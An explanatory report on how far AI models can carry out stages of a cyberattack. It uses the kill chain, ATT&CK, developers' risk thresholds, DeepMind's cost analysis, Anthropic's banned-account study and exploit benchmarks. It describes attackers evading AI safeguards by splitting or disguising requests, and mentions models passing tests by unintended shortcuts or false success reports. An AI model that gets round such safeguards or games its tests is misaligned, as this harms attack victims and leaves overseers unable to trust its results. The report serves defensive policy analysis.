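# How far AI can carry out a cyberattack, and when it might enable transformative ones

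## What is a cyber kill chain, and what would make an attack transformative?

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to get into, spy on, disrupt or damage someone else's computers. The attackers may be teenagers or military units, and they may want ransom money or a rival state's missile designs. Almost any serious attack takes many steps, and until recently a person had to carry out each one or write a program that did. AI systems that write code and operate software tools can now do part of that work. To judge how much they can do, and whether they could enable transformative attacks, we first need to know which steps an attacker has to complete and how a transformative attack would differ from past ones.

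### The seven stages

Security specialists call the sequence of steps in an attack a kill chain. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2020) took the phrase from American military targeting doctrine and applied it to computer intrusions in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. The three worked at the arms maker Lockheed Martin, and their paper first came out in 2011; 2020 is the date of a later copy. They had in mind well-funded groups that pursue military and commercial secrets for years. Their chain has seven stages. Suppose such a group wants to steal pump designs from Tarnbrook, a fictional company that supplies waterworks.

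1. Reconnaissance is the choice and study of a target. The attackers read Tarnbrook's website and the programme of a trade fair, and note the names of five engineers who will speak there.
2. Weaponization means packing an exploit together with a program that gives remote control. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can abuse; an exploit is the code or procedure that abuses it. The attackers hide theirs in a document that looks like the fair's timetable.
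3. Delivery gets the package to the target. Here it goes by email, with a polite note from a supposed organiser.
4. Exploitation happens when an engineer opens the document and the hidden code runs. Attackers can also do without a software flaw and work on the person, for instance by talking someone into running the program.
5. Installation leaves a backdoor on the engineer's laptop, so that the attackers can come back.
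6. Command and control is the link between the backdoor and a server that the attackers run. From this point they can type commands on the laptop from anywhere.
7. Actions on objectives come last. The attackers look for the pump designs and copy them out, or they use the laptop as a stepping stone to other machines.

Somewhere around the fourth and fifth stages the attackers have gained initial access, the first foothold inside a target's systems.

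It is called a chain because one failed stage stops the attempt. Hutchins and colleagues supported this with a case from their own company, Lockheed Martin. On 3 March 2009, five people there received an email about an aeronautics conference, with an attachment that exploited a flaw in Adobe's PDF software. A near-copy followed the next day. On 23 March, a third email arrived with a PowerPoint file that used a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no fix because the software's maker does not yet know of it. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and did not patch it until May. But the attackers had sent the email through the same internet address as the 4 March email and included the same backdoor. The defenders already knew both, so they blocked the attack at delivery.

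From this, the three Lockheed Martin researchers concluded that attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders. The evidence is thin, because it is one company's account of its own successes, and few companies have a team like Lockheed Martin's. The argument also assumes that attackers reuse tools and infrastructure, and so give themselves away, because making new ones for every attempt costs too much. That assumption would weaken if AI made a new backdoor nearly free. This is one reason why *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, centres its analysis on the cost of each stage.

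### After the first foothold

The kill chain describes in detail how attackers get in, but it is vague about what they do next. Tarnbrook's designs are probably not on the laptop of the engineer who opened the email, so the attackers still have to locate and reach them. The seven-stage model puts nearly all of that work in its last stage.

ATT&CK, a catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, fills in the gap. MITRE started it in 2013 for a research project on spotting intruders already inside Windows networks. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the reason for an action and a technique as the way of doing it. For example, an attacker whose tactic is to get hold of passwords might use the technique of copying them from a computer's memory. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes the catalogue as a record of real-world observations, and most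 of its entries come from public reports of incidents. The catalogue is therefore good on methods that attackers have been caught using, but it is unlikely to include one that nobody has reported.

BlackBerry's comparison of the two models listed 14 tactics for office networks. In April 2026 MITRE split one of them, defence evasion, into stealth, which covers hiding among legitimate activity, and defence impairment, which covers switching off or damaging security tools (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). The list now has 15 tactics, 12 of which come after initial access. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, a vendor's guide to the change, notes that attackers' behaviour did not change with the list.

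At Tarnbrook, those tactics might play out as follows. The attackers find out which machines the laptop can reach (discovery). They steal a password (credential access) and use it to gain an administrator's rights (privilege escalation). Then they move from the laptop to a file server and on to the design office (lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others in the same network). They gather the files, send them out, and perhaps scramble the originals to cause damage. They may have to return to earlier steps several times because a password fails or a server holds only invoices. This is why MITRE leaves its tactics unordered, whereas the kill chain runs in one direction.

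This part can be harder if Tarnbrook has active defenders, people or systems that watch the network and respond to intrusions as they happen. It can also be harder if the attackers want to stop the factory rather than copy its drawings, because they must then reach its operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as power grids, pumps and factory lines. MITRE has a separate catalogue for industrial control systems, with its own tactics for interfering with a physical process.

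### Who does the work, and what a test can show

Suppose now that the attackers have a capable AI model. They might run the attack themselves and turn to it for help, and how much better they do with it than without it is the uplift. Or they might give an AI agent, a model that can run programs and act on the results, a goal such as "get the pump designs" and leave it alone. An attack in which the agent chooses and carries out the steps, after a human, if anyone, has set the goal, is an autonomous attack. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), AI developers typically build the cyber parts of their safety policies around these two dangers. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.)

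Rodriguez and colleagues further divided uplift into gains in capability and gains in throughput. A student who can now write the exploit for Tarnbrook, and never could have before, has gained capability. Throughput increases when a skilled gang attacks fifty pump makers in the time it used to spend on one, even if its members have learned nothing new.

Evidence about uplift is only weak evidence about autonomy, and vice versa. An agent that gets stuck halfway through a network may still greatly help someone who can correct it, while one that completes a whole attack alone may add little to a team that could already do the same. The Forum also noted that developers' policies mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally leave out the expert, well-resourced groups that could do the most harm.

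Researchers measure uplift in controlled trials that give some participants AI and others only ordinary tools such as search engines. They measure autonomy mostly with two kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag task, the model solves a self-contained hacking problem by retrieving a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated network where a multi-step attack can run safely, and it more closely resembles the part of the attack that ATT&CK describes in detail. Researchers often report results with a token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, as a measure of the computing used. Some condense many results into a cyber time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

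None of these exercises is a real attack. As the Frontier Model Forum pointed out, a capture-the-flag task specifies exactly what to look for, and a published solution may have been in the model's training data. Cyber ranges may also have no defenders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that relevant material had been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recent serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on that test than OpenAI's previous model, and found and used two zero-days while doing it. Its ability was therefore real, though the perfect score on ExploitBench is weak evidence of it.

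A model that can carry out an attack won't necessarily cause harm. An attacker first has to get access to the model. They also have to get past the developer's safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules), unless they use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. Then the attack has to work on a real network with active defenders. Even a completely successful attack on Tarnbrook would not be transformative, because the damage would amount to a bad year for one pump maker.

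### Scale, depth and consequence

"Transformative" has no agreed definition. Loosely, it describes an attack, or a wave of attacks, that does far more damage, or needs far less skill and money, than those seen so far. These are rather different worries, so it helps to name them separately.

Scale means many more victims for the same money. A gang that could afford to attack only Tarnbrook can now attack every pump maker in Europe, though each attack may be ordinary. One of the cyber thresholds in Meta's safety policy covers this kind of harm, specifically widespread economic damage from fraud and scams carried out in bulk.

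Depth means that attackers without experts can break into hardened targets, which have up-to-date software and strong protections. Amazon's threshold, for example, covers a model that would let someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.

Consequence means damage on a national or systemic scale, regardless of how the attackers got in. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for deciding which AI abilities call for which precautions. It defines harm as severe when thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or when economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

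The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' thresholds as of January 2026. It found no consensus on how much uplift is "significant" and little consensus on what security a well-protected target should have, so two developers could test the same model and disagree in good faith about whether it had crossed a threshold.

An attack can be extreme in one sense and unremarkable in the others. Large numbers of simple scams have scale but no depth. An amateur who reads the mail of a well-guarded ministry has achieved depth, but possibly with no lasting consequence. An attack that takes little skill could cut off a city's water supply if someone never changed a default password.

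NotPetya, which the Forum lists as a historical precedent for catastrophic attacks, shows how much the senses can differ. In June 2017 this malicious code went out through a tampered update of a Ukrainian accounting program. It copied itself from machine to machine without further instructions and made the data on them unusable, first in Ukraine and then at multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military and said the attack had caused billions of dollars in damage across Europe, Asia and the Americas. The usual estimate is about $10 billion.

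NotPetya ranks very high on scale, because once it was released, reaching another victim took its makers almost no effort. It also ranks high on consequence, though OpenAI's threshold for severe economic damage is more than ten times the damage it caused. It ranks low on depth. A state's own specialists built it, so it did not give amateurs any new abilities, and it spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier, though stolen passwords also carried it to some patched machines. NotPetya shows that very costly attacks were possible before any AI model could hack. A model that can break into hardened systems will not necessarily produce one.

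### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's policy has two cyber levels, and because the company has since declared that its models reach the upper one, the exact wording matters.

OpenAI rates a model High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by running whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets automatically, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that would be useful in real attacks. The level is mostly about scale, because the danger OpenAI attaches to it is a greater volume of the attacks that already exist, though the words "reasonably hardened" add a little depth.

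The Critical level also has two alternative conditions. The first is that a model equipped with tools can, with no human help, find and write working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that, when told only a broad goal, it can come up with a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry out the whole attack. Both conditions are about depth. OpenAI mentions consequences only to explain its concern, writing that a lone actor who hacked military or industrial systems could cause catastrophe. A model can therefore be Critical before anyone has been harmed, and an attack as costly as NotPetya would not by itself make a model Critical.

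OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and during development as well for models at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September, it said Astra was the first model to reach that level.

The evidence OpenAI published with that decision fits the first condition much better than the second. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that broke out of the browser's protective enclosure and ran commands on the underlying computer. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control. In the Tarnbrook case, these abilities would cover exploitation and privilege escalation, which are among the hardest parts, but not picking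 the five engineers, crossing the network unnoticed or knowing which drawings are worth stealing. The announcement includes no test of a complete attack. Whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" critical systems is also a matter of judgement, and OpenAI both wrote the standard and decided that its model had met it.

Astra was the only model with this rating until 5 November 2026, when OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built specifically to find and exploit security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers (Mehraj, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, Reuters). The standard may also change. In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to suit more capable models (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

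## Which stages of an attack does AI make cheaper?

Every stage of the attack on Tarnbrook takes time, expertise, money or effort. The attackers spend hours reading about the engineers, need a specialist to write the exploit, rent servers, and work to avoid getting caught. AI could reduce any of these demands, but the reduction would matter much more at some stages than at others. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published a method for identifying those stages, in the same paper that split uplift into capability and throughput.

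### A price index for attacks

Google DeepMind (2025) used records from Google's Threat Intelligence Group to analyse over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, in 20 countries. The attempts covered the whole kill chain. Some people wanted to know who worked at a target organisation, some wanted to make a fraudulent business email more convincing, and others wanted help finding sensitive documents in a large set of stolen files.

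The researchers used these records, public incident reports and interviews with security experts to assemble a set of typical attack chains. They mention seven but describe six: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a website with traffic until it fails), interception of messages between two parties, SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web form) and zero-day attacks. They chose chains that were common, did serious harm and seemed likely to benefit from AI.

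In each chain they then looked for the bottlenecks, the stages that had always taken ingenuity, rare skills or a lot of manual work. They built tests only for those stages, aiming to measure how much easier a model made them: how long the work took with and without AI, how often it succeeded, how much expertise the user still needed, and whether the model could repeat the job on many targets.

The last step was to combine the measurements into one figure, the "cost differential score", using a "basket of cyber goods". A statistics office tracks inflation by pricing the same basket of bread, rent and fuel every month. DeepMind's basket contains attack chains, and the idea is to price it again whenever a new model appears, giving more weight to the most common or most serious attacks. If the basket's price drops sharply, attacks in general have become cheaper, even if no single test result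 looks alarming.

A fixed basket of attacks will tend to understate how much attackers save, because they switch to whatever has become cheaper, much as shoppers buy chicken when beef gets expensive. But the researchers chose some of the attacks in the basket because they expected AI to make them cheaper, which would overstate the fall in cost for cyberattacks as a whole. It is hard to say which error is larger.

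### What the tests found in 2025

The first version had 50 capture-the-flag challenges, which DeepMind developed with outside organisations so that the answers would not already be in a model's training data. Some required finding and exploiting a flaw in a single program, some required completing a task without setting off security software, and others required working through a small simulated network.

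DeepMind ran them on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which later models have long since overtaken, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The model solved 12 of the 50 challenges: both of the trivial ones, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded in 16% of all attempts. DeepMind judged that it could neither carry out a complete attack nor give much help with a serious one.

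The differences between skills were more surprising. The model solved 40% of the challenges about staying hidden and 30% of those about writing malicious programs, but only 11% of those about reconnaissance and 6% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. These percentages are rough because they come from small groups of tasks. The researchers thought hiding was easier for the model because it seldom requires a long series of error-free commands. Over long sequences, the model kept making small errors, such as using an option that a tool did not have. When a standard approach failed, it often tried slight variations instead of a new idea.

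Even the 40% depended on how much information the model had about the defence. With details of how the detection worked, it found a file without setting off the alarm in half of its attempts, compared with one in twenty without them. Real attackers are usually closer to the second situation.

By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It solved two of the 11 through an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly. The conditions were also more generous than in the first tests, which allowed 30 commands per attempt. The newer agent could search the web, and a challenge counted as solved if at least one of 10 to 200 attempts worked.

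Google expected to run out of hard tasks, so it commissioned 13 new challenges that each simulated a complete attack, in which the model had to find the target, exploit a flaw, explore the network behind it, and then exploit a second flaw. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, even though it could do nearly all the expensive steps of an attack individually.

### The stages that stay expensive

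The remaining stages limit how much AI can lower the cost of a whole attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the attack on Tarnbrook costs $100,000, with $60,000 spent on writing the exploit and $40,000 on everything else. If an AI model cuts the cost of the exploit by 90%, to $6,000, the whole attack still costs $46,000, a fall of 54%.

That is a large saving, but much less than 90%, and a better model won't add much to it. Even if the exploit became free, the attackers would still have to pay the other $40,000, so the attack could never be more than 2.5 times cheaper than it was at the start. In general, if a stage makes up a share *s* of the cost and AI cuts the cost of that stage by a fraction *c*, the new total cost is 1 − *s* × *c* of the old one, and the attack can become at most 1 / (1 − *s*) times cheaper. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much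 a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

This limit makes some developers' safety thresholds more demanding than they first appear. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) collects the few that contain numbers. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks. In the Tarnbrook example, even a free exploit would fall far short of that unless the other stages also became 75% cheaper. A draft policy that OpenAI published in 2023 suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks. Cutting the cost of writing the exploit by 90% would easily meet that threshold, because the exploit writer would get through ten times as much work, but the whole attack would be only about 2.2 times cheaper. A model could therefore far exceed OpenAI's proposed threshold,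 which measures productivity on particular tasks, while falling far short of Magic's, which measures the cost of the whole attack.

Which stage is the bottleneck also depends on the number of victims. Suppose the same exploit works on fifty pump makers. The attackers pay $60,000 once for the exploit and $40,000 per company for the rest of the work, a total of $2.06 million. Making the exploit free would save them less than 3%. If AI instead cut the cost of the work at each company by 90%, the total would fall to $260,000, about an eighth as much. In bulk attacks, reducing the routine work repeated for each victim can therefore save more than eliminating a difficult step done once.

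The calculation applies only to attackers who could already have paid for every stage. The student who gains a capability from AI could not have carried out the attack before, so there is no earlier cost to compare. If the model supplies only the exploit, the student still has to find a way through Tarnbrook's network.

Data on the real cost of each stage of an attack is hard to find. For its risk modelling, Google took more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, asked one or two experts about each for the cost of every stage, and estimated how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate. This is a sensible start, but with so few experts per attack, the figures could easily be wrong by enough to change which stage looks like the bottleneck.

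### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

We can also look at where attackers choose to use AI. The most detailed public evidence comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done and matched the activities to ATT&CK, which gave them 13,873 observations.

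The accounts had used AI for all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK and for 482 of its sub-techniques, but had used it very unevenly.

| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any method | 84% |
| Developing attack tools of any kind | 69% |
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 55% |
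| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

The categories overlap, since most accounts did several of these things. The median account used 16 techniques.

Lateral movement looks even rarer as a share of observations, at 0.7%. Privilege escalation made up 2.4%, and taking data out of the network and damaging systems made up 2.8% each. These figures exaggerate the gap a little, because ATT&CK lists dozens of ways to evade defences and an account that tries several is counted once for each. Still, only 54 of the 832 accounts used AI for lateral movement. Most of the attackers used AI to help them prepare, but few had it make decisions inside a victim's network.

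Evasion ranks high in the table and was also the strongest skill in DeepMind's tests, but the two results are only partly comparable. Much of the banned accounts' evasion work was disguising a program so that antivirus software would not recognise it, which an attacker can do on their own computer before the attack begins. DeepMind's tests required the model to avoid detection while it worked.

Most of the malware was not new either. The 2026 data breach report from Verizon, the American telecoms company, covered AI-assisted attacks. According to a summary by theCUBE Research, a technology analyst firm, most AI-assisted malware work used well-known techniques with many public examples, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved techniques with few public examples. This is more consistent with AI helping people write malware faster than with it helping them write malware they couldn't write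 before, at least for people who already had the skills. However, the report isn't independent confirmation, because Anthropic supplied Verizon with 11 months of the same kind of data.

### How use changed over the year

Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of AI for account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist in a network) rose by 8.9%, and its use for automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Its use for developing attack tools fell by 12%, and its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, concluded that attackers were increasingly using AI in the later stages of an attack. Guru and colleagues called the shift subtle and found that the most common techniques had hardly changed. The direction is plausible, but comparing two half-years isn't enough to establish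 a trend.

They also gave every account a risk score out of 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33% to 56%, though the researchers acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the increase. They treat lateral movement as the clearest sign of a dangerous attacker. The 54 accounts that used AI for it averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole group. This comparison is partly circular, because an attacker already moving through a victim's network will score highly for possible harm.

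Attackers' skill made little difference to how many techniques they used. The least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques is no longer much of a guide to who is behind an attack.

The number of techniques also doesn't show how they fit together. The operators of a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in late 2025 used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts, but they got the maximum risk score because they had Claude link the steps and carry them out. ATT&CK has no entry for using AI this way. Adding up costs stage by stage can also miss its effect. Someone has to read the result of one step, decide on the next and start again when it fails. If an agent takes over that work, the attack can get much cheaper without any single stage changing much.

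### Why rare use is hard to interpret

The 6.5% could be low for several reasons besides the current limits of AI. Many attacks fail early, and an attacker who never gets into a network has no reason to ask for help moving through it. Others may have got in and used ordinary hacking tools, or switched to another company's model or an open-weight one, where Anthropic could not see them. Some may have asked Claude for help and been refused.

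How the accounts were selected adds to the uncertainty. Anthropic could only ban people it had caught, and the researchers kept only the cases with enough detail to map. Careful attackers who split their work across several accounts, or made each request look innocent, are probably underrepresented, and they may well be the ones who would use AI in the later stages.

The study's main limitation is that it records attempts. An account that asked for malware is counted even if the program never worked or never reached a victim. The study also had no comparison group of similar attackers working without AI. The 67% therefore shows that writing malware is a popular use of Claude among the attackers Anthropic caught, but we can't infer from it how much money or time any of them saved.

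## How good is AI at scouting targets, deceiving people and breaking in?

Controlled tests can show whether AI helps attackers. Many of them cover the early stages of the chain, up to when an engineer at Tarnbrook opens the document and the attackers' code runs.

### Scouting and phishing

Phishing means sending a message that tricks someone into opening a file, clicking a link or giving away a password. The email to Tarnbrook's engineers is spear phishing, because the attackers wrote it for particular people after reading about them. That reading takes time, so criminals have usually sent one generic message to thousands of people instead.

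Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to spot phishing, has repeatedly tested simulated attacks by AI and by human specialists, counting how many employees fall for each. In 2023 the AI's emails fooled 31% fewer people than the specialists' did. By November 2024 they fooled 10% fewer, and in March 2025 they fooled 24% more. These differences are relative, and only two or three employees in a hundred fell for either kind, so AI's lead in 2025 came to about one extra victim for every 200 people. Hoxhunt also has a reason to publicise a win for AI, because it sells training.

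Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested whether chatbots would write phishing emails aimed at older people, then sent some of the emails to 108 senior volunteers. About 11% fell for them. That rate is high enough to make a bulk campaign worthwhile, but the study had no matching set of human-written emails, so we can't tell whether AI made the volunteers any more likely to click.

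Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) did make that comparison in an earlier study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They split 101 participants into four groups, which received either generic phishing emails, emails by human experts, emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself, or AI emails that a person had checked and improved where necessary.

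| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

The system searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and used it to write the email. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and wrong in 4%. Gemini 2.0 Flash did poorly at reconnaissance in Google DeepMind's tests, but those were capture-the-flag tasks, which require one exact answer. A profile only has to contain something that would make an email believable, such as a talk the person is about to give.

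AI and the human experts tied, but with roughly 25 people in each group, the true difference could easily be 25 percentage points either way. The gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be due to chance, but it mostly reflects the advantage of a personal email over a generic one, which the human experts achieved as well. AI reduced the work of writing such emails. The attackers probably couldn't use it to write Tarnbrook's five engineers a much better email than a skilled fraudster could, but they could send equally personal emails to five thousand engineers at other companies. This is mainly a gain in throughput, though attackers who write badly or don't speak the engineers' language would gain capability too.

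All three tests used models that are now old, so they may understate what AI can do. But a click alone doesn't get an attacker in. The email first has to get past the company's filters, and even after clicking, the engineer may refuse to enter a password or run the attached program.

### Malware that attackers could have bought

Writing malicious software was one of the most common uses of Claude among the accounts Anthropic banned. But criminals have been selling and renting out malware for years, often with updates and customer support, so someone who wants ordinary ransomware doesn't need a model to write it.

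The people who gain most from AI may be those who sell malware. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 described one seller who used Claude to build ransomware, which he sold for $400 to $1,200. He seemed unable to write the encryption or the evasion features without help. AI gave him a new capability, but his customers gained little, because they could already buy ransomware from many other sellers.

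AI helps skilled developers build attack tools faster. In January 2026 the security company Check Point described VoidLink, a sophisticated toolkit for attacking Linux servers. Its investigators concluded that one person had probably built it, mostly with an AI coding tool, and had a working version within about a week. In the developer's planning documents, the project was to take several teams many months, but AI wrote those documents too, so they are a poor guide to how long people would have needed. Check Point had found no victims at the time.

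AI also makes it cheaper to have malware that nobody else uses. Rented malware has usually been used against other companies already, so security firms may recognise it. A model can write a new version for each target, which weakens the Lockheed Martin researchers' argument that reused tools help defenders detect attackers. But this is only a difference of degree, since criminals also sell services that disguise malware, and defenders can still recognise a program by how it behaves once it runs.

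### Finding a flaw is only the beginning

If the attackers can't talk anyone at Tarnbrook into running a program, they need a software flaw. Getting in that way involves three different jobs, although people often say that an AI "found a vulnerability" or "hacked" a program as if the two were the same.

Suppose the engineers' document reader miscalculates the size of certain tables. The first job is to notice the mistake in the code. The second is to make a document that triggers it, usually crashing the reader, which proves that the flaw is real and that an outsider can reach it. A crash alone is nearly useless to a thief, so the third job is to build a reliable exploit. This is a document that makes the reader run the attackers' program every time instead of crashing, despite laptop protections designed to prevent this.

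Many benchmarks go no further than testing whether a model can crash software. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reviews several of them. One covers 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 software projects, and its main criterion for success is a crash. In another, models used 56% of the flaws tested to crash the core of the Linux operating system. These results help people decide which flaws to fix first, but they give little indication of how many of those flaws a model could use to take over a machine.

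### The AI Security Institute's tasks

The longest-running public series of results comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. AISI has 95 short capture-the-flag tasks at four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. They test skills such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code, breaking weak encryption, attacking web applications and writing exploits. To retrieve the flag, a model often has to do some version of all three jobs, though on a small target designed to be solvable.

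Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations, succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI gave it five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

When AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it compared four models on the expert tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists their average success rates:

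| Model | Expert tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted that the gap between the two models is within the margin of error. More importantly, a second company had reached the same level within weeks, with a model it was selling to the public.

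Mythos Preview scores lower here than the 73% AISI first reported, and neither Digital Watch nor The Decoder gives a reason. The most likely reason is chance. All four percentages in the table match whole numbers of successes out of 105, which would fit 21 expert tasks with five attempts at each. This is only an inference from the decimals, but if it is right, Mythos Preview succeeded 72 times in the later comparison, five fewer than the 77 that would give 73%, and three fewer than GPT-5.5. If each attempt had a 70% chance of success, luck alone would often shift the score by four or five percentage points.

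AISI may also have changed some of the tasks, or the software that connects the model to its tools. A change in the model is a less likely explanation. AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview after its first report, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version did better on cyber tests, so it shouldn't have lowered the score.

How long a task takes people is an imperfect guide to whether these models will fail at it. Six tasks in AISI's suite would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a twentieth of what it had in the expert tests. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted the limit. AISI pointed out that AI easily completes some tasks that people find hard and struggles with others that people do quickly.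 But six tasks is a small sample, and the models might have done worse on a different set of long tasks.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, saw a similar jump on its own private tasks. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reported that the best models scored close to zero on the hardest tasks until the middle of 2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Part of the rise came from better software around the models, which Irregular didn't keep constant. Irregular also isn't fully independent of AISI, because it helped build AISI's advanced tasks. Still, leaked answers alone don't easily explain why both sets of tasks went from nearly impossible to mostly solvable in the same period.

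### How far up the ladder?

ExploitBench directly tests how well AI can break in. Lee and Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University chose 41 real flaws in V8, the browser component in which GPT-6 Astra later found its two zero-days, and left all of V8's normal protections on. V8 is a hard target, and Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws.

Each model received a description of the flaw and the code of the fix, so the test leaves out the first job, finding the flaw. Attackers are in a similar position when they study a security update to attack people who haven't installed it yet. The model then had to work its way up through 16 steps. The lowest steps only require running the faulty code, and the next ones require triggering the flaw. After that, the model has to gain some control over V8's memory, which V8 keeps inside a sandbox, an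 enclosure designed to contain the damage. Higher steps require getting out of the sandbox, and the top one is arbitrary code execution, which means making the computer run whatever the attacker likes.

A program checks every step, so no person or second AI model has to judge whether an exploit is convincing. To get credit for controlling memory, for instance, the model's code has to read or write secret values that change each time, and it has to succeed in three randomised rounds in a row. This tests reliability fairly strictly and prevents a model from passing by falsely reporting success.

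The table shows how many of the 41 flaws some of the models took to each level, counting the best of three attempts.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Some control outside it | Arbitrary code execution | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
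| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview did equally well on AISI's expert tasks, but their results here are far apart. A benchmark that counted only crashes would have shown a modest difference, 27 flaws against 37. The large gap comes from the sandbox, which GPT-5.5 rarely got past. A higher turn limit would probably not have helped the weaker models much, because their failed attempts ended at many different points, with no cluster at the 300-turn limit.

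The software around a model made some difference. With OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-5.5 completed one exploit, for less than $18. When the researchers' program sent occasional reminders to submit work or keep going, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8. A low score may therefore partly reflect a poor choice of tools. But none of these changes brought another model close to Mythos Preview's 18 completed exploits.

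As a rough estimate, three attempts at each of 41 flaws, at $204 per attempt, cost about $25,000, or about $1,400 for each flaw that Mythos Preview exploited. That is a seventh of Google's reward, but the reward isn't the same as the cost of a specialist's time, and the $1,400 leaves out the cost of the people who prepared the test and supplied the fix. Even so, a stage that took up $60,000 of the invented budget for the Tarnbrook attack may now be much cheaper, at least when the flaw is already known. On a typical flaw that it exploited, Mythos Preview succeeded in only two of three attempts.

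### Kimi K3 and the best closed models

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used the same 41 flaws to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot was about to release it as an open-weight model.

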